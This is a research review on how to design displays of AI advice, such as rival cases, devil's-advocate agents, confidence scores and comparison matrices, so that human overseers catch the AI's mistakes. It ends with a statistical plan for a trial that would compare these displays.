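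Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about violence risk. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Answering first can also make people cling to their answer, as the doctors who wrote their own lists before seeing AMIE's suggestions seem to have done.

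A better reason to ask first is that advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with no money at stake, people withheld judgment 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with AI advice. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. An overseer who admits ignorance before reading the advice at least leaves a record that someone else should check the answer.

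The case for showing people the alternatives early is less clear. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes earlier experiments on expert witnesses, who may favour whichever side hired them. Giving people three alternative scenarios after they had read the case file didn't reduce this bias. In later experiments, people who learned of an alternative before reading the file evaluated the case no differently from people who didn't.

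### Should the system argue back?

An AI system can object to whatever conclusion people are moving towards, rather than display a second case. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this with 350 people in 120 small groups in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A statistical model advised the groups, but it was right in only a little over half of the cases because the researchers had deliberately trained it on biased data.

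In some groups, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate. It argued against either the model's advice or the group's majority view, and it either made three short criticisms at the start or took part in the whole discussion. Only the version that argued against the advice throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.047), probably by no more than about 7 percentage points. Because four versions were tested, one result this close to the significance threshold could easily be chance.

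More importantly for oversight, none of the versions significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. The successful version also lengthened discussions by about 200 words, and people in those groups gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and to their teammates' information. This supports Cohen and colleagues' argument that an evaluation should measure whether people recover from errors, as well as how confident they feel. Some groups learned to ignore the devil's advocate because it repeated itself or asked about information they didn't have.

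A successor with a newer model produced a larger effect, but on a different problem. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew facts that the others didn't, so the group had to pool its information. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and raised an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 57% of these groups and in 33% of the groups without help.

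GPT-5 achieved this without knowing the candidates' ratings, so it helped people use their own information. But the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the same groups also received summaries and encouragement. Groups that GPT-5 helped were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, right or wrong, so part of the improvement may come from groups that would otherwise have favoured the right candidate by two votes to one. Nobody received a recommendation, so the result provides little evidence about catching an adviser's mistakes.

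An AI objector may also make it easier for junior people to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant felt less isolated because the AI system also disagreed with the majority, though another doubted it was worth the effort if the decision stayed the same. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested letting junior members send their objections privately to the AI system, which then raised them in its own words. This protected their anonymity but often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied.

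### How many rivals, and with what numbers?

If a question has only two possible answers, the display should show both. Open questions are harder because a longer list is more likely to include the right answer, but it takes more reading and draws probability away from the answers already on it. No experiment has varied only the number of rival cases, so any fixed limit is a guess. A reasonable design would show two or three answers in random order, since people tend to favour the first, and add a line for "none of these" with its own probability.

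If overseers give probabilities, the form should make them add up to 100%, a correction that improved accuracy in the trials of ACH.

A display can also show the AI system's own probabilities, but the evidence for doing so is weak. In the experiment with meals, people who saw how confident the AI system was whenever it was unsure did no better than people who saw only its explanation. A confidence score is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues corrected GPT-5-mini's stated confidence to match the model's accuracy as closely as possible, which gave a Brier score of 0.174, where lower is better. Stating the model's average accuracy every time would have scored about 0.21, so the corrected figures added some information, but they added none on the deception tasks. Designers should therefore check the scores on the same type of question before displaying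 them.

Rival cases take time to read, so it makes sense to show them only when the AI system is unsure. Xu and colleagues did this, showing cases for the model's two most likely answers. The best combination of people and model was then right on 69.3% of all questions, the same as when people answered the uncertain ones unaided. The model's own answer was still used for at least 93% of the questions, which left little room for improvement, and the experiment was far too small to detect a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point. This approach misses the model's confident errors, so an overseer could also look for them by reading rival cases for a random sample of the confident answers.

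Time matters most when overseers can't check everything. If a second case doubles the time per answer, an overseer checks half as many answers in a day, so she must catch at least twice the share of errors in them to find as many in total. In the fact-checking experiment with ChatGPT, the share of errors workers caught rose from 35% to 56% when they saw both sides. That is 1.6 times the original share, which is less than the doubling she would need.

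### GroundWork

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people compare claims using a collection of documents. A language model extracts the claims, the evidence for them, the assumptions that connect the two, and any objections. The user can then select rival claims and see them in a matrix, with evidence in rows and claims in columns. This is the ACH layout that did little better than plain text in the British experiment, but GroundWork puts the most diagnostic evidence at the top.

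The model rates whether each item of evidence supports or opposes each claim, and the user can overrule a rating, open the source or set an item aside to see what changes. The model can suggest additions to the user's argument, but only the user can accept them. In one demonstration, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its gap in the supply of rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence fits both answers. For instance, the country's reliance on China shows it is vulnerable now but doesn't show how quickly it could build new factories.

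Another demonstration shows why counting the evidence can mislead. A researcher looks for evidence that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment, and finds 16 items in favour, 12 of them from studies in mice, and four against. But in the trial with patients, 27.7% responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone.

Vink and colleagues wrote these demonstrations themselves. In hour-long video sessions, they also showed the tool to a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist, all found through their own professional contacts, and the experts compared it with how they usually work. Both were useful for improving the design, but nobody measured whether GroundWork made people more accurate, saved them time or helped them notice the model's mistakes.

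The sessions did suggest that, besides support and opposition, each row of a matrix should show where the evidence came from, how old it is and how reliable that kind of source tends to be. The lawyer gives a Supreme Court decision precedence over lower-court decisions, and the immunologist treats papers that haven't been peer reviewed as less established. The data analyst worried that an automatic matrix could take away the understanding he or she gains from organising documents by hand.

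### What official standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their analysis in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. One of the directive's nine standards for good practice requires analysts to "incorporate analysis of alternatives". Others require them to explain their uncertainty and to distinguish evidence from assumptions. According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the standards date from 2007, and a later amendment to the directive requires annual training in them.

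The standard on alternatives doesn't require a matrix or equal space for each conclusion, so an analyst could recommend one and explain why the others are less likely. The rules apply to the agencies' analysts, not to AI advisers in general. They are based on a judgment about good practice, not on trial results showing that readers decide better when they see alternatives.

### A trial that could settle the question

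The existing experiments leave out comparisons an organisation would need before choosing a display. A better trial would randomly assign people to receive no help, a recommendation with an explanation, a case for each answer, or quotations alone. It would also score the AI system's own answers to the same questions, which requires no extra participants.

All three displays should draw on the same sources, so that they differ only in presentation. The quotations should come from both cases, so that they don't all favour the system's answer. People who read both cases should still see the system's answer, and a fifth group could test the effect of hiding it.

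The AI system should choose its own answers and make mistakes at its usual rate. Researchers can then score people's answers separately for right and wrong advice, as Mishra and colleagues did. If a question has more than two answers, they should also record whether people who rejected wrong advice found the right answer. In the experiment with meals, when the AI system's suggestion was wrong, people with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time and made a different mistake 26% of the time.

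The main outcome should be accuracy on the questions the AI system gets wrong. In several earlier experiments, people who read a recommendation with an explanation got between 35% and 45% of these right. Suppose the true figure is 40% and a useful display would raise it to 50%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the number of judgments of wrong answers needed in each group is

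n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 385

People also have to judge the AI system's right answers, so the total depends on how often it errs. For each group to judge 385 wrong answers, it needs 385 / 0.25 = 1,540 judgments if the system errs on a quarter of questions, and 7,700 if it errs on one in twenty.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent. But some people are better than others at spotting errors, so several judgments from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong answers each person judges and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments. The table assumes ρ = 0.1.

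| AI accuracy | Answers each person judges | Wrong answers among them | People per group | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 5 | 108 | 2,160 |
| 95% | 20 | 1 | 385 | 7,700 |
| 95% | 100 | 5 | 108 | 10,800 |

The wrong answers should also vary from person to person. If everyone judges the same five, the result may depend on peculiarities of those five, however many people take part. If the researchers compare each of the three displays with the other two, a standard correction for multiple tests raises the 385 to 513. They could avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance, such as showing both cases versus showing a recommendation.

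Even the larger trial, with 7,700 judgments per group, could show that people caught more errors without showing whether they became more accurate overall. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, a drop of only about half a percentage point in how often people accept its right answers would cancel a 10-point gain in how often they reject its wrong ones. If people accept about 90% of the right answers, the trial would measure that drop only to within about one point either way. Even with no drop, detecting the resulting half-point rise in overall accuracy would take about 67,000 judgments per group.

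How much this matters depends on how the researchers weigh the two kinds of mistake. If they count accepting a wrong answer as 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, it would take a loss of 10 points, rather than half a point, to cancel the gain, and a trial of this size could easily detect a loss that large.

### What happens after the first week

People's behaviour may change as they get used to a display. They might learn which arguments to distrust or stop reading the second case. In the fact-checking experiment with Gemini, the advantage of quotations disappeared among more practised workers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of computer assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

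One proposed design gives some people the assistance throughout, gives others none, and has the rest start or stop at different times. Comparing new users with experienced ones on the same day would show how the effect changes with use. Comparing people who have just lost the assistance with people who never had it would show whether relying on it has affected their own skills. This design estimates the overall effect less precisely than a simple comparison of two groups, so it would suit a follow-up better than a first trial. For rival cases, the follow-up could test whether people who have read hundreds of ready-made objections become better or worse at thinking of their own.
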